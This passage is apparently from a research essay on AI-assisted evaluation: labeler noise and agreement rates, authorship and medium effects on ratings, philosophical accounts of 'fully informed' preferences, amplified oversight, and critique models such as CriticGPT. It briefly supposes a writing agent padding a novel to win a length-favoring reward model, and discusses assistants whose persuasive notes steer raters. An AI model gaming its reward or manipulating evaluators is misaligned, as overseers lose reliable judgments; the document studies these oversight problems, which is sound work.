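If the nurse's flips are random, she is as likely to move from a to b as from b to a, so about half of her 20 changes should go towards the response that the assistant's notes favored. If 18 of them do, chance is a very poor explanation, since random flips would go that way 18 or more times only about once in 5,000 attempts.

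This arithmetic assumes that the flips are independent, but often they aren't. If the nurse remembers Monday's answer and repeats it to be consistent, the retest will overstate her stability. If she thinks the matter over on Tuesday and changes her mind for good, Thursday's verdict isn't a slip. A third session helps detect this, because with independent flips her first and third verdicts should match as often as her first and second.

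In the kidney study, however, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become bored with reading all eight.

The value of p also varies from pair to pair. Suppose the nurse always gives the same verdict on half of her 100 pairs. To reach 20 changes overall, she must change 40% of her verdicts on the other half, so p is about 0.28 there. A developer who tests an assistant only on the close calls should expect 40 changes in 100 from chance alone.

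### Agreement between people

The same formula applies when two people each judge a pair once. Two labelers with identical settled preferences and p = 0.11 would disagree on 20% of pairs. Disagreement between labelers is therefore evidence of different standards only if it is more frequent than the disagreement between one labeler's repeated judgments of the same pair.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives detailed early figures from an OpenAI project in which labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Researchers judged some of the same pairs. Excluding ties, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time across the training data, and with each other 72% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives almost the same rate, 72.6%, for the labelers who later worked on InstructGPT.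 If two people wanted exactly the same thing but each independently flipped 17% of their judgments at random, they would also agree about 72% of the time. Without a retest of the same labelers, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was about what makes a good summary.

The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

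The rise could mean several things. One researcher may have corrected a mistake by pointing out an invented detail that the other had missed. One may have changed the standard by persuading the other that brevity should count for more. Or one may have given in. Any mixture of these could produce the 95%, and the researchers may also have discussed cases that were easy to settle.

A follow-up could have the researchers judge new comparisons separately after their discussion. If they still agreed 95% of the time, they would have come to share a standard. If agreement fell back to 65 to 80%, the discussion would have settled only the cases they talked about. Even a shared standard might not be the user's, so if labelers agree more after reading an assistant's notes, a developer shouldn't take that as progress towards what the user wants.

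Stiennon and colleagues also raised agreement without any discussion, by taking the majority verdict of three labelers. On pairs that several labelers had judged, this increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The gain is smaller, but it comes from averaging out individual errors rather than from persuasion.

Recent agreement figures depend heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas generated by AI systems. Two human annotators gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time but preferred opposite ideas in 10% of cases. In most of the rest, one saw a tie where the other had a preference. Two AI judges gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, so a developer who used AI judges to estimate normal human disagreement would have greatly underestimated it.

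Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, calculated how many raters it takes to get a dependable score. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had people score both responses from 1 to 100. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses and not from who rated them or from chance. For a single person reading text it was only 0.24. If r is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is:

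kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three raters bring it to about 0.49 and nine to about 0.74. Adding raters would be a good use of money if the developer wants the average preference of a group, but it won't help the nurse if her preference differs from the average. To find out whether it does, the developer has to ask her more than once.

Some researchers repeat items to separate differences in taste from noise. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative, had every participant repeat the same 20 scenarios. It treated differences between participants as real preferences and used each participant's own inconsistency to measure noise. People can be consistent and still disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the pair again in reverse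 order. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating similarity isn't the same as stating a preference, but the pattern suggests that people applied their own standards consistently.

Individual standards are hard to estimate from the amount of feedback most people give. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants and found stable differences in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long responses. But the median participant had six conversations, which was too few to estimate those differences well. Personal information improved predictions of participants' other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's combined preferences improved them by 1.11 points.

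In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of the participants back two years later to talk to new models. A model trained on each person's own earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's. Tastes may have changed in two years, or the earlier ratings may have contained too little information about each person. Either way, a few old ratings would be a weak baseline for judging how an assistant has changed one user's preferences.

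The stability of group judgments is much easier to measure. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot responses and repeatedly split the data into random halves. Results from the two halves correlated at about 0.97. Averages can therefore be very stable even if many of the individual judgments behind them would change on a second look.

This limits what a group average can detect. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers use. In most batches they included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group as a whole didn't drift much, but the rate could also stay constant if half the labelers became stricter and half more lenient.

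### The same words in a different setting

Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to read the responses or to hear a synthetic voice read them. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and about nine rated each response in each medium. The response with the higher average score was the same for readers and listeners on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance.

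That number overstates the effect of the medium, because two groups of readers would also disagree with each other on close pairs. On the prompts where an AI rater found the least difference between the responses, a single person's rating matched the full panel's winner only about half the time. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants gives better evidence. In that model, switching medium didn't favor either response overall, but on individual prompts it typically shifted the gap between the two scores by around 13 points.

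The listeners also used the scale differently. When readers named a winner, their scores for the two responses differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 points for listeners. Longer responses scored higher in both media, but the advantage was bigger in text. A developer who collects unassisted verdicts from readers and assisted verdicts from listeners could therefore record changes that the assistant's advice did not cause.

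Information about who wrote a response can change verdicts too. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using *Exercises in Style*, the French writer Raymond Queneau's retelling of one anecdote in 99 styles. They paired English translations of 30 of his versions with versions by GPT-4. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

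Without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. With correct labels this fell to 47.8%, and with swapped labels it rose to 61.5%. The difference between correct and swapped labels is 13.7 percentage points, or 0.28 on Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Only the label above the text changed, and random assignment makes it hard to explain the difference by anything other than the labels.

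It is less clear what people were responding to. The label on the human version named Queneau and his translator, so some participants may have deferred to a published author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels, but only on AI judges, and they didn't ask the human participants to explain their choices. Explanations might not have answered the question, since experiments on choice blindness show that people can give reasons for choices they never made.

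The label seems to have mattered less where people could check the answer. One exercise bans the letter e, which GPT-4's version used nine times. When this version was labeled as human-written, only 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a clear rule can keep a misleading label from swaying people's judgments. Labelers have no such rule for most of what they judge in a chatbot's response, such as tone or helpfulness.

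AI judges were more sensitive to authorship labels than people were. Across 13 models, the gap between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points. If one of these models assisted with evaluation and was given the authorship labels, it could pass its bias on to a labeler who had not seen them.

Wording also affects people's judgments. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. When one person rated both requests in a pair, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100, the maximum, and a reworded version 0.

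Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this isn't harmless noise, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Part of that gap could be an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, when the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer who drops inconsistent labelers to get a cleaner baseline may end up with a stricter one, and would then measure the assistant's effect against a standard that the original group didn't hold.

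## Choosing the standard an assisted judgment should meet

Suppose the woman choosing between fantasy novels judges a batch of pairs on her own, then judges them again with an assistant's notes, and changes far more verdicts than chance can explain. The developer knows that the notes affected her. But training the reward model requires one verdict per pair, and the developer can't tell from the number of changes which of her two verdicts to use.

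### Four verdicts on two novels

Suppose the ending of novel a, from the earlier pair, depends on details planted in the slow middle flagged in the notes, while novel b moves quickly and ends neatly. The user still wants a book to get lost in, and she reads for twenty minutes before bed. She picks a after sampling a few chapters of each, but picks b after reading the notes.

The simplest standard is her unassisted verdict. Nobody directed her attention, so there is a strong case that the choice of novel A is her own. But she based it on a few chapters, and if she missed that one of the books stops halfway through the story, it would be odd to hold her to that choice. If she had time to read both novels in full without any notes, her verdict would still be unassisted but much better informed.

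Recursive reward modeling trains on her assisted verdict, novel b, which is the easiest verdict to collect when the outputs are too long or technical for her to judge alone. But it is flawed as a standard, because if whatever she says after reading the notes counts as correct, then by definition no assistant can mislead her.

Another possible standard is the verdict she would give if she were fully informed. This allows both of her actual verdicts to be wrong, which seems right. But nobody can collect the fully informed verdict, so somebody has to estimate it, and they could easily end up estimating their own taste instead.

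Finally, the developer could wait and ask her later, when she knows how things turned out. OpenAI's promise, after the sycophancy episode, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction points towards this standard. Leike and colleagues also suggest that "downstream real-world outcomes" could provide feedback on how the user divides up an evaluation. This works well for code, which either crashes or doesn't, but the outcome of choosing a novel is harder to define. Suppose she takes novel b, finishes it in a month and enjoys it, but a month later can't remember the hero's name. She still hasn't read novel a, so she can't say whether she chose well. If she reads it next, she may judge it differently because novel b has got her used to a faster book.

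Later verdicts also take a lot of labor. At 250 words a minute, a 150,000-word novel takes ten hours to read, so comparing two takes 20 hours. At that rate, InstructGPT's comparisons would have taken a million hours of reading, about 50 times the human labor the project used.

| Standard | Novel it favors | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted verdict | a | Her choice before she sees any notes | She may have missed something she cares about |
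| Assisted verdict | b | Her choice after she reads the notes | It counts as correct however the notes influenced her |
| Fully informed verdict | a or b, depending on what "informed" means | An estimate | The person estimating may rely on their own taste |
| Later verdict | Unclear until she has read both | Her opinion after about 20 hours of reading | It arrives late, and the reading may have changed her taste |

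### What counts as being fully informed

Philosophers and economists have worked on the fully informed verdict for decades, mostly to explain what is good for a person. Their accounts differ in ways that matter for an evaluation assistant.

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behavior, from her true preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Voorhoeve describes a similar account by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which covers only the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after ideally extended deliberation, in a calm mood, with full pertinent information and no errors of reasoning.

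In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate times. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. The information has to be available, which roughly means that the science of the day or public evidence supports it. Brandt ruled out influence through somebody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced moods.

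Most evaluation assistants would break Brandt's rules against evaluative language and appeals to prestige. "The middle drags" is evaluative, and a note that opens with the assistant's record of spotting bestsellers appeals to prestige. "Nobody leaves the castle between chapters 14 and 22" would be fine, because it lets the user decide whether she minds.

In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's informed self acts as an adviser to his actual self. Something is good for him if he would want himself to want it when considering his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and with no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveler craves milk, which would make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

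David Lewis's 1989 dispositional theory of value holds that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Valuing something means desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. David Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. On this account, two pages from chapter 16 might help the reader more than any number of facts about the book. Lewis's definition also allows for a reader who enjoys fast novels but wishes she enjoyed slow ones.

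Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts can favor different novels. Someone who reasons with the greatest possible care, in an ideal state of mind, may have the patience that novel a requires, so Harsanyi's conditions could well favor a. Railton's informed adviser would have to consider that the actual reader reads for twenty minutes a night and falls asleep. The adviser might love novel a herself and still want the reader to pick b. Railton's account seems better suited to evaluation, because the system will serve the actual reader.

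### Whether anyone could be fully informed

These accounts assume that one person could take in everything relevant and still have a single point of view. Sobel doubted this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He was criticizing theories in which a fully informed version of a person compares all the lives she might lead. She could learn what those lives are like from the inside by living them one after another, or by living each with no memory of the others and recovering all the memories at the end.

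If she lives them one after another, her earlier experiences change the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another one would have been like as her first. Plot twists in novels raise the same problem, because a reader who knows who the traitor is can't find out how the book reads to someone who doesn't. A complete plot summary would therefore tell her more about the novel but make it harder to judge the experience she is choosing.

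The amnesia version avoids this, but it produces a separate verdict from within each life, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the verdicts if they conflict. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raised a related problem. What a person can appreciate depends partly on her character, and perhaps no single character can appreciate every option from the inside. A being that could do so might not be recognizably her, and it isn't clear why she should defer to it.

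Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's objections, that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The reader in the example cares about pace partly because she has only twenty minutes a night. A version of her with unlimited time might not care about it at all.

Sobel's argument has some decent replies. The main complaint in *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's summary of the debate, is that the argument depends on an ideal judge who never makes a mistake. Any ethical theory would fail that test, because anyone applying it will meet questions they can't answer. If the judge can make mistakes, she can also work with incomplete information. Gwern also reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion to compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, another defender, argues that a judge could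 assess a life correctly without adopting the point of view of the person living it. A reader commenting on the summary points out that some lives may simply be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

These replies seem mostly good enough for evaluation. The user only has to compare two books, not all the lives she could lead, and a developer can record a tie. Sobel's objection still matters on this smaller scale, because the user can't judge a book both knowing and not knowing its ending. Whether an assistant tells her the ending or leaves it out, she won't be fully informed.

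### The order in which information arrives

Loeb's (1995) objection to Brandt's account concerns how a person receives information. Informed desires are appealing because they seem to be improvements, not just changes. But if the vividness or timing of the information affects what a person ends up wanting, the information may have caused the new desire without giving her a reason for it.

The order in which the reader learns facts is the clearest example. If she learns that novel a has a slow middle before she starts it, she may be impatient by chapter 10. If she first learns how much the ending depends on those chapters, she may read them looking for clues. She has the same facts by the end in either case, but her choice could still depend on which she learned first.

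Let I be the set of relevant facts, and let V(s) be the reader's verdict after she receives those facts in sequence s. "Her fully informed verdict" refers to a single verdict only if V(s) is the same for every sequence of the facts in I. Five notes can be put in 120 orders. Even if all twenty available notes are true, the assistant can select five in 15,504 ways and present them in about 1.86 million sequences. The reader can follow only one sequence for each pair of novels, because she can't forget the notes and start again.

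The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same worry to whole lives in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He imagines someone who eventually learns everything, but whose final values depend on what she learned, read or experienced first. He also considers a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists but contains no false statements or errors of logic. If reading it is part of becoming fully informed, an altruist's fully informed self is an egoist. The altruist might call this change in her values brainwashing before she reads the novel and insight afterwards.

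One reply is that order effects may wear off, because Brandt's procedure repeats the information. Someone who has thought about both the pace and the ending thirty times may no longer be affected by which came first. This seems plausible for small differences in emphasis, but it is much less plausible for the egoist novel, since a person who has become an egoist may interpret everything else from an egoist's point of view when rereading it.

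A different reply is to give the information to Railton's adviser, whose preferences about what the actual person should want are supposed to depend less on how the information is presented. Loeb agrees that Railton does better here than Brandt, but argues that the improvement weakens the connection between what is good for a person and what could motivate her. A person who can't see the appeal of the adviser's choice might ask what it has to do with her.

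### Why the informed verdict should count at all

Even if there were exactly one fully informed verdict, we would still need a reason to let it overrule the verdict the user actually gave. In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) raises this problem for theories on which a person's desires make things good for her rather than merely detecting what is good. These theories usually appeal to idealized desires, and Enoch argues that they have trouble explaining why those should count instead of her actual desires.

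He gives the analogy of putting a new battery in a watch, which makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would serve no purpose. Similarly, if the reader's liking for a novel makes it the right novel for her, it is hard to see what better information is supposed to improve.

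Enoch also considers the answer that the informed verdict might match our intuitions about what is good for people, but he thinks a theory needs some further reason, or the adjustment looks ad hoc. People do ordinarily try to get informed before they trust their desires, but he thinks the best explanation is that they believe there are independent facts about value and are trying to track them. He concedes that his argument is much weaker against someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

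Sobel replies that what the option would be like is an independent fact to get right. He compares this to testing which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the person's palate between samples, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavors. These precautions help her find out what each flavor is like, and the tester can take them without knowing in advance which one she ought to prefer. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If the reader picks novel b because she thinks it is the first book of a finished series, but the author agent never wrote the rest, her choice wasn't really for the book in front of her.

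This is a good answer, and it limits what an assistant should do. It justifies giving the reader information that gives her a more accurate idea of the book, but not telling her that fast books are better. Similarly, an ice cream tester can clean her palate before tasting, but the assistant shouldn't tell her that sophisticated people prefer pistachio.

Enoch also thinks that actual desires are the natural starting point for anyone who wants a person's good to suit that person. Sobel answers that people don't normally find good advice alienating. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse the advice because they don't yet have the desires they'd form after hearing it. The local plays much the same role as an evaluation assistant, which is a point in favor of assisted judgment. But the visitor can check the advice by tasting the food that evening,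 while a user who relies on notes about a long codebase may never find out whether the notes were right.

Sobel also discusses a more cautious position, which he attributes to Donald Hubin. On that view, authority belongs to what a person already wants for its own sake, and information only helps her find the means. Disappointment with what she gets is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This would give a developer a fairly clear procedure, in which the reader first says that she wants a book to get lost in, and the assistant can then tell her anything that bears on whether novel a or novel b is that kind of book. But people often can't state their ends so neatly. A brisk pace might help her get lost in a book, or she might want it for its own sake, or she might not have had a view on it until she read about it in the notes.

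*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is Enoch's response to Sobel's reply. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have missed how different the roles of idealization can be in a theory of this kind. Idealization can also play different roles in evaluation. Asking someone twice to remove a careless slip is a mild form that few people would object to. Giving her new facts goes further, and changing how much she cares about pace goes further still. A reason for asking twice doesn't automatically justify the other two.

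### Where to stop idealizing

Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong about what they value, but doubts that an idealized self can settle the question, because full information would change a person more than it sounds. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't follow. That version may have discovered something wonderful, or may have become alien to the person he started as.

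Telling these apart by checking the process requires a way to choose which process should do the checking. A person's current attitudes may conflict or be mistaken, and using her idealized attitudes to make the choice would make the definition circular. The idealized person's approval of how she got there doesn't help either, because, as Carlsmith points out, someone who has been brainwashed could easily approve of the brainwashing. A developer who asks users at the end of a session whether the assistant's notes were helpful faces a milder version of this problem, because the notes may have influenced the answer.

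There is also no natural place to stop adding deliberation. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, someone could always ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or another group to check the first group's work. Any stopping point looks like a choice that more thought might have changed.

The extreme case is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Very roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. This goes well beyond informing the reader, because it also imagines changes to her character and history and combines her resulting wishes with everyone else's. No developer could use it to decide between novels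 a and b, whatever its merits as a distant ideal.

Carlsmith's partial solution is to tolerate the vagueness. His possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If he were about to devote his life to that, their agreement would be good evidence that he was making a mistake. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers and decides for himself how far to trust them.

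This seems the most useful idea in the debate for someone who runs evaluations, because the developer doesn't need a complete description of the fully informed reader. If nearly every reasonable way of informing the reader changes her verdict in the same way, the developer can fairly call her original verdict a mistake. If some ways lead her to novel a and others to novel b, there may be no informed verdict to find, and the developer should be wary of claiming that the assistant has corrected the reader.

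### The standards in proposals for AI-assisted evaluation

The 2018 proposal aims at the user's intentions but collects judgments she makes with AI help. It says she needs enough help to evaluate outcomes, but not that she should be fully informed. Leike later called for human judgments at each stage, which adds a check on the assistant, but the more capable agent is still trained on assisted judgments.

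A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is more explicit. It uses the term "amplified oversight" for a group of methods that includes recursive reward modeling and debate. The aim is for a human to give feedback on a superhuman system's output that is as good as it would be if they understood all the reasons the system produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

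This is a fully informed standard, and its second condition takes Harsanyi's careful reasoning to the limit, so it faces the same question of where reflection stops and whether it would always lead to the same conclusion. The standard also depends on there being a "correct decision." Whether a program has a security flaw is a fact that reflection can get right or wrong, like the time in the watch example. But if the user is choosing which novel they would rather read, Enoch could reasonably ask what makes the decision correct.

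The information condition covers only the system's reasons, while Harsanyi and Railton ask for the facts about the person's options. Knowing the system's reasons would greatly help in catching deception. If the writing agent put ten slow chapters in novel a because its reward model gave high scores to long books, the reader would probably want to know. But she could understand every reason for the slow chapters and still not know how it would feel to read them.

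Shah and colleagues illustrate the method with a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a human could quickly judge whether those lines are flawed given what the clients originally wanted the contract to do.

In this example, the standard is what the clients intended before any assistant got involved, which can differ from what they would want after unlimited reflection. A couple who ask for a contract to start a restaurant together might, with enough reflection, decide not to start one. A reviewer using their original intent as the standard would look for errors in the partnership terms, while one using their ideal reflection might recommend abandoning the contract. For most contracts, reviewers will find mostly the same flaws under either standard, which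 makes this a good but easy case for the method.

The same paper discusses biases in human raters, where the choice of standard also matters a lot. People sometimes make decisions they wouldn't endorse on deeper reflection, and Shah and colleagues expect this to affect ratings. For example, reward models often favor longer responses, perhaps because informative answers tend to be long or because tired raters use length as a shortcut. Shah and colleagues add that raters might have a baseline preference for longer responses even when the quality is the same.

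But whether this is a preference or a bias depends on the standard. If the standard is the user's unassisted verdict, her liking for long answers is a preference. It becomes a bias only if she would reject it on reflection or regret it later. One remedy in the paper is to model human biases and correct the feedback for them. This could help with clear errors, such as favoring whatever response comes first. But a developer who corrected for length would be replacing the user's verdict with an estimate of what she'd say after reflection, and she might never see the estimate.

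The standard also depends on whose reflection counts. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and write that designers have a policy in mind for how the AI should behave. This focus on the developer makes sense in a paper about severe harms, because a system shouldn't do whatever a malicious user intends. But it means the ideal judge in amplified oversight may be an overseer applying the developer's policy. However well informed, that overseer may not be the person who wants to read the novel.

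### What a real assistant can approximate

A real assistant gives a person some of the relevant information, in one order, with limited time to think about it. It can still come close to meeting some of the philosophers' conditions, most easily by correcting factual errors. If the reader believes novel b is complete, but the last chapter stops mid-battle, the assistant can show her the last page. She would consider that an improvement, and it would count as one under all four accounts.

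It can also follow most of Brandt's rules about language. The assistant can write that nobody leaves the castle for nine chapters, avoid the word "drags", and make no claims about its own expertise. Even with neutral wording, its choice of facts isn't neutral. A note about the castle draws attention to pace, and the assistant could instead have reported that eleven details in those chapters return at the end. Giving both facts is better than giving either alone, but the assistant is still treating these two as more important than the hundreds it left out.

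Lewis's standard of imaginative acquaintance is harder to meet, because summaries are a poor substitute for reading. The assistant can help by choosing passages for her to read. Ten pages from the slow middle would take her about ten minutes and give her some idea of whether she minds the pace. But she wouldn't learn what those pages are like after 250 others, or how she'd feel about them once she reached the ending.

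Some relevant considerations may be impossible to put into notes. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system may act on statistical patterns, or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language. A writing agent might choose one sentence over another for such reasons, much as a novelist might say only that it sounded better. They want oversight methods to take these reasons into account, but it is hard to see how an assistant could convey them to a reader. If it offers a neat explanation instead, the reader may feel better informed than she is.

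Persuasive explanations carry another risk. Shah and colleagues warn that if the assistant gives the rater a convincing answer, she may defer to it every time, which could remove the benefit of having a human involved. Her verdicts would look well informed because she had read all the notes, but they would be the assistant's. Unlimited reflection is supposed to protect against this. The nearest practical substitute is to give her more time, let her return to the pair a few days later, and allow her to reject the notes.

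The choice of standard should depend on why the verdicts differ. When the assistant has corrected the evaluator's mistake about what the output contains or does, the assisted verdict is usually the better one to train on. When she has the same facts and has only started to give pace more weight, the developer has much less reason to prefer the assisted verdict. The best option is probably to keep both verdicts and pay her to read some of the disputed pairs in full, which provides a verdict that is both later and better informed, without assistance. At 20 hours a pair, the developer can afford this for perhaps a few dozen pairs.

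The developer can't show her the same pair of notes for the first time in both orders, but can vary the order across similar pairs. If she moves towards the faster book whether she first hears about the slow chapters or about the ending they set up, she may well be discovering that she prefers fast books. If she sides with whichever note came first, the notes have changed her verdict without making it better informed.

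## Measuring how much an evaluation assistant changes judgments

A developer who shows evaluators an assistant's notes will want to know how many verdicts the notes change. The two best-known experiments came from OpenAI, in 2022 and 2024, and tested critiques, which are short written descriptions of flaws in an output. The models are now old, but the designs are worth studying because later work has inherited some of their problems.

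### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticize topic-based summaries, which cover only one aspect of a passage. One summary was supposed to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the setting is a video game, since the king turns out to be Steve from Minecraft.

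For the main experiment, the researchers collected three kinds of summary: one written by the model, one written honestly by a labeler, and one written by the same labeler with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. One labeler criticized each summary without help, and another criticized it with help from up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. Labelers with help could click a button to copy a critique into their answer and then edit it.

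Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws than unassisted labelers. On model-written summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 for assisted labelers. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted labelers also found more major and critical ones.

Assisted labelers took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those, so the critique count partly measures how much text the model supplied. The labelers weren't necessarily careless, since a good critique may need no editing. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary without assistance, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques, and 1.31 when they saw eight. The researchers could therefore nearly double the measured effect by showing twice as many critiques.

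The deliberately flawed summaries provide a better test, because their writers had recorded the flaw. Labelers found it 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it. The 18-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the assistance probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The writers also judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. This is decent evidence that labelers weren't just repeating invalid critiques, at least on flawed summaries.

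Some of the help was still trivial. In one randomly chosen sample, all five of the model's critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals" in a summary about human rights. A labeler who saw them might lower her rating for a mistake she would otherwise have ignored.

The critic had also learned from the same pool of labelers it was helping. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using their models to make labelers more careful. That seems right, and it would bring the assisted ratings closer to what those labelers would say when working carefully, though they still wouldn't know about the nurse's mortgage.

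### What the model detects but doesn't describe

An assistant can only draw attention to flaws that it puts into words. To find out what gets lost, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate the probability that a summary contained any flaw at all. They then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries:

- The model estimates the probability of a flaw in each summary, and the researchers keep the one with the lower probability.
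- The model writes a critique of each summary, a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the researchers keep the summary with the less severe critique.

If the probabilities lead to better choices than the critiques, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out. This gap appeared with topic-based summaries and didn't shrink as the models got larger. Among artificial tasks, it also appeared on logic puzzles but was reversed for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

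Some of what the critiques leave out may not be worth saying. The researchers suggest that a model could recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws, without having found one. Critiques can also catch bugs that a classifier misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a probability score doesn't fully measure what a model could tell a labeler.

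The gap could still affect a choice between two novels. Suppose an assistant rates novel b as likely to be flawed because its dialogue is flat, but the only flaw it can describe is that the hero's eyes change color in novel a. That note is accurate, but it turns the reader against novel a, which the assistant scored higher.

### Finding bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code, using reinforcement learning on labelers' comparisons of critiques. Labelers often couldn't tell whether a critique was right, so the researchers first had them insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The labelers described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They could then judge a critique by whether it mentioned a bug they knew was there.

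The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, meaning mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier labeler had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones, but less typical of the mistakes that models make. Neither set covers the natural bugs that everybody misses, which are the ones an assistant is most needed for.

The labelers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On natural bugs, labelers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think the main reason is that people working alone made fewer comments, and the second is that they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

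In the human-machine teams, CriticGPT filled in the form before the labeler started. Labelers often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone.

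The labelers were therefore mostly filtering what the assistant wrote. This is useful, although having the assistant fill in the form first may discourage thorough checking. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a weak tendency for annotators to leave errors in AI-written labels uncorrected, which saved them work. Filtering also can't add what the assistant left out. The reader could delete a note about pace, but the notes might never prompt her to say that she wants a book to get lost in.

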